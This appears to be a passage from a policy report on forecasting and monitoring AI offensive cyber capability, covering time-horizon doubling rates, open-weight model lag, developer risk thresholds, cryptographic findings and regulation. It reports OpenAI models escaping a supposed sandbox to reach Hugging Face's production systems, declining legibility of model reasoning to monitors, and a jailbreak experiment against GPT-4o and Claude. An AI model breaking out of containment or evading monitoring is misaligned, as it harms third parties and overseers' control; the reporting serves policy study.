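Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a separate estimate with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm measured a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI also calculated a rate for software tasks from METR's results. The last column of the table applies each rate to a horizon of 16 minutes.

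| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | 16 minutes becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 1.5 hours |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.1 hours |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 4.9 hours |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 9.2 hours |
| METR data, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 14 hours |

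Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May, AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The February figure still appears to be its latest published doubling time, and METR's chart of software horizons also ended in May, with Claude Mythos. No comparable growth rate therefore exists for the months when models beat Zero Energy, which happened sooner than AISI had expected.

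### The case for extrapolating

METR's method for estimating a model's horizon does not assume exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of METR's analysis, point out that the estimate does not use the model's release date. The steady growth appears only when someone plots the horizons against release dates.

There is also a plausible explanation for it. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and the model has a small chance ε of failing at each. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly:

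n ≈ 0.69/ε

A model that fails at 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing about 69 in a row, and one that fails at 0.5% has the same chance of completing about 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this horizon, even though accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that error rates typically fall as a power of the computing used in training, so if computing grows exponentially, the horizon should too. This is a simplification, because real agents can recover from some errors. It also gives no reason to expect steady growth if spending on computing levels off.

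The trend is also better established than any single point on it. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI models raises every model's horizon, so the slope stays much the same. Leaving out any one model keeps AISI's February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If the current horizon were ten times too high, a forecast based on it would be off by only 3.3 doublings, or about 16 months at AISI's rate.

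The similar rates for cyber and software tasks suggest that much of the progress in hacking comes from general improvement in AI. In *Import AI 452*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls AI an "everything machine" whose abilities tend to expand broadly with each generation. If that is right, forecasts of cyber capability can draw on evidence from other fields.

### The case against

Estimates of the growth rate are sensitive to the choice of starting year and task set. Lyptus got a doubling time of 9.8 or 5.7 months from the same study, depending on the starting year. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days (METR, 2026), which raises the implied growth over a year from about 10-fold to 17-fold.

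Individual horizons are very uncertain, mostly because there are so few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in METR's data, the range that mattered most in 2025. According to Understanding AI, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, equivalent to almost 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. David Rein of METR has warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy". METR (2026) also found that other reasonable choices of curve could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and double the 80% ones.

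AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without some failures, a curve cannot show where success begins to fall, so results like these barely limit how long the time horizon could be.

Six successes on six long tasks do not even establish an 80% success rate on long tasks in general. By the formula applied earlier to Zero Energy, a model that solves all six might be able to solve only 61% of such tasks (0.05^(1/6)). Repeating the same six does not help. AISI would need at least 14 different long tasks, all solved, to rule out a rate below 80%.

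The token limit, only a fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges, keeps the horizon measurable but understates it. Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens and reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the results, reports that the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the firm's own doubling time, that increase equals ten months of progress. Since newer models gain more from extra tokens, a fixed limit probably understates the growth rate too.

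Sudden jumps are harder to interpret. Small gains in reliability on single steps compound over a whole attack, so steady improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough on a single range. This does not explain the jump in April, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above the trend in the horizon itself.

Part of the confusion about the size of that jump came from comparing different versions of the same model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much better at developing exploits. Scores on several benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show the difference, so a forecaster using them would have thought progress was levelling off when it was speeding up.

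Faster growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than those budgets. The cyber results of spring and autumn 2026 show no sign of a slowdown, but they do not contradict the prediction, because the slowdown could still come in 2027.

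On balance, the evidence supports planning for time horizons to grow several times over in the next year, but it doesn't establish whether they will grow threefold or sixfold. AISI says its curve is not a prediction.

### Problems without a human completion time

The method fails completely for an unsolved bottleneck, because t is the time successful people took and nobody has succeeded. METR uses expert estimates for tasks it could not time properly, but an expert who has never seen a solution cannot say whether finding one would take a month or be impossible. Past failures give at most a lower limit on the time. Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack that Mythos Preview found in 60 hours. Those 60 hours are the model's working time, so they cannot be used as t.

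*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long a task would take a human without timing anyone on it. It infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. This could save evaluators a lot of money on ordinary tasks. But if every model fails, the results again give only a lower limit. If a model solves an open problem, an estimate of 40 hours would mean that the problem was about as hard for models as tasks that take people 40 hours, not that a person could have solved it in that time.

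A more basic difficulty is that an unsolved problem may be hard because it needs a new idea, not because it takes a long time to work through. Horizons grow when models make fewer mistakes in long sequences of steps. Euler's solution to the Königsberg problem takes a few minutes to carry out, and the hard part was thinking of it. A model that could reliably do a year of familiar work might still miss such an idea, and one with a much shorter horizon might find it. The doubling time for cyber horizons therefore can't be used to predict when an encryption method will next be broken.

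### How far behind open-weight models are

It also matters to defenders how soon anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the delay at four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the delay was six to ten months.

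The best open-weight model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 narrow tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and was seven months older. In The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

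Whether open-weight models are catching up in capability depends on how fast the best models were improving. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, closed models' time horizons were 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as open-weight models' in 2025 and 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in 2026. If it was 8 months in 2025, the ratio that year was only 1.7 to 2.4, and the capability gap has not narrowed even though the delay has shrunk.

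Price may matter as much as the delay. A full attempt at a range, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker on The Last Ones, doing worse than Sonnet 4.5, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. With a delay of four to seven months, open-weight equivalents of those models would have appeared between August and November 2026. The assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that open-weight models soon caught up at least partly, but one model is not enough to show that the delay is constant.

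### Agents that could run a campaign for months

The most ambitious extrapolations concern agents that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help. A forecast from March 2026 considers agents at least as capable as a sophisticated criminal group, meaning about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million. Its rough estimate is that such agents will arrive between late 2028 and spring 2030.

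The calculation takes a 50% horizon of one working month, or 192 hours, as its target:

doublings needed = log₂(target / current horizon)

The calculation uses software skill as a proxy for the work of setting up and running an operation, and AISI's cyber tasks as a proxy for the attack itself. GPT-5.2 had a software horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025, 4.9 doublings short of the target. The best cyber horizon in mid-2025 was 1 hour and 20 minutes, 7.2 doublings short. The table repeats the calculation with other published figures.

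| Skill and starting point | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 h 34 min (original forecast) | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Software, same start | 4.2 months | Summer 2027 |
| Cyber, 1 h 20 min (original forecast) | 8 months | Spring 2030 |
| Cyber, same start | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| Cyber, 3.1 h, Lyptus with 2 million tokens | 5.7 months | Late 2028 |
| Cyber, 10.5 h, Lyptus with 10 million tokens | 5.7 months | Early 2028 |

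The second and fourth rows are approximate because they apply growth rates measured at 80% success to horizons measured at 50%. Switching to AISI's newer rate brings the cyber date forward by two years. Raising the target from one month to six would delay that date by only 12 months at the newer rate, or 21 months at the older one.

One month is probably too low a target for the standard the forecast sets. Ten people working for three months do 30 person-months of work, and reaching that target would take another 4.9 doublings, or roughly three more years at the original rates. But many copies of an agent could do much of that work in parallel. The right target is probably between one and 30 months, but nobody has timed a whole campaign in a way that would settle it.

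A 50% success rate may also be too low for steps that allow no second attempt, such as copying out data without raising an alarm. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its 80% horizon is then about a third of its 50% horizon, and by the same formula its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working month would have a 99% horizon of less than three hours. That may be enough for the few steps that have to work the first time. Where attackers can easily retry, a success rate well below 50% would be enough.

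The forecast's weakest assumption is that the two sets of tasks cover the skills a campaign needs. Neither set does much to measure whether an agent can stay hidden for months, coordinate many other agents or adapt to defenders' responses. An agent with all of these skills will arrive only when the slowest to improve is good enough, and in Irregular's tests evasion hardly improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

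The dates are also for when such an agent becomes technically possible, which may be well before criminals can use one. If the developer gave only vetted customers access, attackers without access would have to steal the model or wait for an open-weight equivalent. The forecast assumed that open-weight models trail by about three months in general capability. AISI's results for cyber tasks suggest a slightly longer wait, if open-weight developers can match whatever advance made the agent possible.

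## What companies and governments monitor now

Nobody can say whether AI cyber capability will grow threefold or sixfold in a year, so defenders depend on someone noticing quickly when a model becomes dangerous. Developers are best placed to notice, because they can test a model with safeguards off before outsiders know it exists. Government institutes usually test later and only briefly. Regulators mostly see what developers choose or are required to write down.

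### The abilities that count as dangerous

Several large developers have published frameworks that define the cyber abilities they would treat as a severe risk. The table paraphrases the main definitions that the Frontier Model Forum had collected by May 2026.

| Company and level | What the model can do | Well-protected target? | Without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Reasonably hardened, for whole attacks | Largely |
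| OpenAI, Critical | Build exploits for unknown flaws in many critical systems, or plan and carry out new attack strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not required | Not required |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | Not required | Not required |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network from beginning to end | Yes | Yes |
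| Microsoft, Critical | Help novices exploit major flaws, or help experts carry out new strategies | Yes, for experts | Not required |

The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. A model that made criminal groups far more productive but always needed a person to direct it might well meet Google's and Anthropic's definitions. It could not meet OpenAI's Critical level or Meta's Cyber 1, because both require the model to do the work itself.

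None of the definitions specifies a test or a score. Meta's is the easiest to check because it describes an outcome, and AISI's Zero Energy range comes close to testing it. No single experiment could show whether a model meets Google's definition, which depends on how much extra harm attackers would do. Several definitions also rely on words such as "significantly" or "meaningful". The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these mean, and that there is little agreement on what counts as good security in a target.

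The frameworks also differ in what has to happen next. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, according to a Korean summary, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra에 대한* (2026). The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for a written case that the safeguards are adequate, which must pass internal review before general release. When Anthropic introduced its definition in 2024, it made a looser commitment to test for the ability, consult experts and consider restricting access, but did not tie the definition to a fixed set of safeguards.

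### The first "Critical" ratings

Until September 2026, OpenAI had rated no model above High for cyber capability. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold because, with suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The evidence came from expert-led tests in which Astra found new vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused Astra about a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols. OpenAI released the model within days of the announcement.

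GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating at its launch in November. On 1 December, AISI said its own results supported the rating for both models.

A model can qualify under OpenAI's definition in either of two ways. The first is demanding because it requires exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. Astra's new exploits count towards this, but whether it fully qualifies is debatable, because it solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. The second requires a model that can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal. Zero Energy had no defenders and involved an unintended foothold, but it is otherwise good evidence that Astra can do this. Since either way is enough, the rating seems reasonable even if the exploit evidence falls short.

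AISI's support is useful because a company has an incentive to rate its own model too low and avoid the cost of extra safeguards. But it reached the public too late to inform anyone's decision about the launch. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, and AISI's results appeared two weeks later.

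Monitoring a model after its release may be getting harder. One way to detect misuse or cheating is to read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. InfoQ reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning reveals about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on the subject and includes an outside evaluation by AISI.

### Whether a new cryptographic attack would count

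The definitions that the Frontier Model Forum collected cover exploits, malicious software, intrusions and fraud. None mentions cryptography or new research methods of any other kind. Nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day flaws as a major warning sign, but a zero-day is normally a mistake in one product rather than a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method.

Some of the definitions could still cover one if read broadly. Google's doesn't limit the method, so a model that broke widely used encryption could qualify if the company expected enough additional harm. Anthropic says its list of examples is incomplete. Microsoft's Critical level and the second half of OpenAI's refer to novel strategies, although OpenAI's requires the model to carry out the attack as well as devise it.

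A definition based on attacks can miss important evidence of new abilities. The attack on HAWK was one of the year's clearest signs of such an ability, but it would probably not have met any of these thresholds because it did not enable an attack on any production system. A developer that followed the wording strictly could record such a result as harmless and wait for one that damaged a system in use, by which time the model would already have the ability.

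The two companies with the most published results go further than these definitions require. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) says that both companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. They have restricted access to their recent findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement doesn't specify which test results would lead the companies to delay a release.

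### The assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI can test a closed model with its safeguards off when the developer cooperates. With an open-weight model, they may have only days after the announcement before anyone can download it. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders at most four days' notice.

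The results in CAISI (2026) place Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model, and well behind the best American models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Exploits with full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
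| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without producing a full exploit because the benchmark also gives credit for intermediate stages. Producing no full exploits in 41 tasks suggests that its true success rate is low. If the tasks were independent, a model with a true rate above about 7% would have less than a 5% chance of producing none.

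Kimi K3 completed the full attack on The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts. Its success rate is therefore uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 2% to 40%. Because the one success shows that the model can complete the attack, the institutes drew the same conclusion about small, weakly defended networks as AISI had drawn for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Four closed models had solved The Last Ones before Kimi K3.

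The institutes also put the models on a common scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task:

ratio of the odds = 10^(d/400)

Here d is the difference in points. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher would solve the task 76% of the time, and one 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and would solve it 91% of the time. The method lets testers compare models that have attempted different tasks, but Kimi K3's position is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve flaws in the V8 engine. The other models' scores come from more tasks in more areas of security, so Kimi K3's position is much less certain. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and ran only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted.

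A ranking by maximum capability also hides the effect of safeguards. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful than the stronger American models to a criminal without special access, and nobody could have recalled it after 27 July.

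### Legal duties and voluntary promises

European and Californian rules give officials some access to what developers know, but neither limits how capable a model may be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Signatories must assess each of these models for four specified risks, including "cyber offence".

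The Code defines this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. This covers lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they can do. Its examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and the scaling up of attacks. The definition is broad enough to include cryptanalysis, although the examples do not mention it.

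A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. It must involve independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must also report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights.

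California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding but narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

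The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much cybercrime. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The part of the definition on cyberattacks includes only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A gang that used a model as an assistant could cause billions in losses without meeting that part of the definition, and so could a government that used a model's mathematical discovery to read stolen files. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. These summaries give officials information about unreleased models, which the companies used to make their recent cryptographic discoveries.

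US federal arrangements depend on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. The signatories are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Nobody yet knows how much these auditors will see, or whether they will look at cryptographic research.

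In the accord's title, "superintelligence" refers to AI in general, in line with President Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). AI researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people in nearly every field. Other US documents now use "Super Intelligence (SI)" to mean AI in general too, so a reference to "SI companies" means AI companies and does not imply that their models have surpassed human experts.

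### The warning of 2 December

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the new term in a joint statement on 2 December. In the text on the NSA website, they announced that American SI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They did not name any algorithm. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but still called for a rapid upgrade of the country's digital infrastructure.

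The same day, the NSA issued a second notice on its own that sounded more alarming. The agency warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Kobie's *Confused by warnings?* (2026) presented the difference as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government.

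That seems too strong, since the NSA also signed the calmer statement. Both can be true because the second notice was addressed to the people who run the government's classified and military networks. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted files in the hope of reading them later, which is a serious concern for those protecting military secrets, even if the threat isn't immediate for everyone else.

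In its guidance, the NSA tells those operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved for such systems, as Matishak and Martin report. Some of these methods are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The NSA does not say in the guidance that anyone has broken them, and it accepts larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap where operators cannot yet upgrade.

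The push to replace older encryption began before this warning. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June, gives government agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. For the most valuable and important systems, the deadlines are 2030 for setting up shared keys and 2031 for digital signatures.

These dates now look slow. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what they found, plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027. A technology company can change its systems faster than a government with decades of old equipment, so the gap doesn't prove the order's deadlines are dangerous. But according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST is also preparing an earlier date for retiring the older standards.

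The episode gives a fair picture of what the government can see. The government learned of the findings from the companies, which say they consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The public learned only that a problem existed. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. The secrecy protects systems that nobody has upgraded yet, but it also prevents independent cryptographers from publicly checking the claim of "no immediate threat".

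### Rumours about RSA and calls for calm

Secrecy left room for speculation that AI companies had broken RSA, which began in October and spread through anonymous posts in November. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had not seen the work, wrote that the rumours seemed trustworthy. According to America 2.0, he added two days later that the breakthrough he had specific information about would pose no imminent danger to any encryption in use.

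Elon Musk then said he was hearing similar rumours about RSA-2048, and on 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was examining the claim. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes both events under a headline that presents the agency as warning of a possible break, but the agency had said only that its experts were reviewing what others claimed.

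Anthropic published four papers later that day, none of them about RSA. Three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The fourth, the paper on ML-KEM, describes an attack that would need a quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that this attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

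This seemed to end the rumours until the agencies issued their statement two days later. The companies have since clarified that the government was referring to findings unrelated to the four papers. The sceptics were right that nobody had shown a break of RSA, but AI companies did have undisclosed results about encryption in use, so the rumour was partly right. People are still guessing what those results are. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used method, are affected. Bruce Schneier reported hearing that one common elliptic curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed any of this.

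Most experts advised moving quickly without panicking. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Investors were less calm, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week while shares in security companies rose, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The same article quotes an unnamed US official as saying that "bank accounts are not being drained" and reports the official's view that nobody needed to hoard food.

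The advice to plan ahead applies whichever algorithm is affected. The Straits Times' *Don't panic* (2026) reports that a speaker at a post-quantum cryptography conference in Amsterdam on 3 December asked who had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, and nobody in the specialist audience raised a hand. One consultant there estimated that the transition would cost the equivalent of 2.5% to 5% of a year's IT budget, spread over several years. Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost far more than a planned one, and warns that rushing could knock important systems offline.

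## What effective monitoring would require

US officials know about the weaknesses in deployed cryptography because two companies chose to report them. Most proposals for better monitoring would make governments less dependent on voluntary reports. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether to focus monitoring on a handful of powerful models or on the systems that people build around models of every size.

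### Whether to control the model or the system

The case for controlling models is that it gives defenders time. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, to get important software repaired before attackers had a comparable tool. Irish Examiner's *Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown weakness in firm's digital defence* names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among those organisations. OpenAI called the approach "fear-based marketing" but later limited access to its own cyber model, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*.

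It is unclear how much time the restriction gains. Anthropic warned, according to eWeek, that Chinese developers were about 12 months behind. But AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones only 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which can also complete it, 100 days after the announcement. Kimi K3 still produced no full exploits on ExploitBench. The restriction therefore probably gained more time against skilled exploit writing than against break-ins at weakly defended companies.

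*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that controlling models is necessary but not sufficient, because offensive capability depends on the model, the scaffold and the way people test them. In the main experiment, the researchers built a small model with 1.2 billion parameters into a pipeline with pattern matching and automated crash tests. The pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a 550-line program, in about four minutes on a consumer laptop. Without the hand-made parts of the pipeline, the model identified only two of the flawed lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

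Another experiment measured safeguards by having a group of small models try to get harmful help from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with 225 attempts on each. AI judges counted 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40.0% of those on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read every response counted as a success, and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of all attempts on GPT-4o and in none on Claude. The judges had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for compliance. A buyer who rejected any model that the judges scored above 30% would have rejected both. The manual figures depend on one person's judgement, but three automated graders also ranked GPT-4o as much more harmful.

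Riegler and colleagues agree with supporters of restriction that it gains time, though mainly against particular exploits in particular products. They also accept that building a good scaffold takes expertise that a typical attacker lacks, but reply that governments and organised criminals have it, and that anyone can reuse a published scaffold. Most importantly, they concede that limiting access is a sensible precaution if a developer cannot know how much more capable a better scaffold would make its model.

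The best answer to the paper is that its main experiment says little about dangerous systems. The researchers had refined the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, and conventional software did nearly all the work. The model's part in the result is:

model's contribution = score with model and scaffold − score with scaffold alone

The paper does not report a run of the scaffold alone. But the only find it credits to the model duplicated another component's, so the model may have added almost nothing. This supports the warning against crediting a model with its scaffold's work, but it doesn't show that a scaffold can make a weak model dangerous on an unfamiliar network.

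Changing the model can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra beat it in every completed run. Riegler and colleagues did not vary model size in their pipeline and do not claim that systems matter more than models, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Restricting the strongest models makes sense, and so does measuring what people can do with them in a good scaffold.

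### Access before release and inside companies

To make testing less dependent on developers' cooperation, *Tipping the Scales* recommends that Congress give a government body the right to conduct or compel evaluations of advanced models, and that it give CAISI a legal basis and stable funding. Developers could otherwise refuse a test or allow too little time for it. The drawbacks of compulsory testing are delayed releases and the exposure of trade secrets. The report suggests using training compute to decide which models to examine, which would spare most developers but could miss a capable model trained with little compute.

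Governments have acquired some of these powers. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and, if necessary, restrict its availability, as Riegler and colleagues explain. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a standing process to review advanced models before release, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. A later president could revoke the order, as happened to the one behind an earlier plan to make developers report their test results.

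Monitoring also needs to cover models that a company uses only internally. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies deploy and contain their models. In July, several OpenAI models with reduced safeguards were running in what the company believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. A check made only at public release could miss such an incident, and officials would learn too late what an unreleased model had already discovered.

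Monitoring models inside companies would be more intrusive than testing them before release, because developers continually produce new versions and inspectors would see their most valuable secrets. One compromise would be to require a test when a company first connects a new model to the internet or to sensitive systems.

### Tests that keep up with models

Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish each capability score as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. Testing with several scaffolds and token budgets would show how much the score depends on those conditions. On The Last Ones, ten attempts with each of three scaffolds would cost about $2,400 at $80 per attempt. Covering smaller token budgets would add almost nothing to the cost, because testers can use the same attempts to see how far each agent had got at any earlier point. Most of the total cost would be staff time,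 since refining a single scaffold took AISI two weeks.

Someone may still build a much better scaffold after the model's release, and it is unclear who should test the combination. Under EU guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A scaffold uses no training compute, so adding one does not make a company the provider. Riegler and colleagues would make whoever assembles the system responsible for testing it, at least when they report or rely on capability figures, but acknowledge that attackers would ignore this requirement.

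Private tests also need regular replacement. Zhuo and colleagues call for benchmarks that keep pace with new attack techniques, and *Tipping the Scales* calls for tests that are hard even for extremely capable models. Replacing tests would address saturation and leaked answers, but new ones take a long time to build. Zero Energy took five months. If the next range took as long, models' time horizons would roughly double before it was finished, at AISI's February doubling time. Designers therefore have to make new tests well beyond the abilities of the models they can test today. Scores from before and after a replacement also can't be compared unless evaluators run some models on both tests.

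### Open-weight models and evidence of misuse

*Tipping the Scales* warns that a government that ignores foreign and open-weight models could first learn of a new ability from an attack. Evaluators need staff and hardware ready in advance to assess a new model within a week, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is expensive to run. They should also repeat the tests when better scaffolds appear. These tests can't lead to a recall, so their main benefit is warning defenders. Riegler and colleagues argue that because open-weight models can't be recalled, their developers should test most thoroughly before release, but a foreign developer may decline.

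Evaluators also need to know whether their tests predict what attackers do. *Tipping the Scales* recommends comparing evaluations and their predicted effects with intelligence about real attacks. Companies hold much of that information and publish only part of it. For example, Google reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. According to CyberScoop, the company declined to name the flaw or the affected software, or say how it had discovered the exploit.

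Google had good reasons to withhold the details, since they could help other attackers avoid detection. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether existing tests would have predicted the exploit. Companies could share such records confidentially with AISI or CAISI, though this would reduce their customers' privacy and might hurt their own reputations. The records would still have a large gap, because developers have no logs from criminals who run downloaded models privately.

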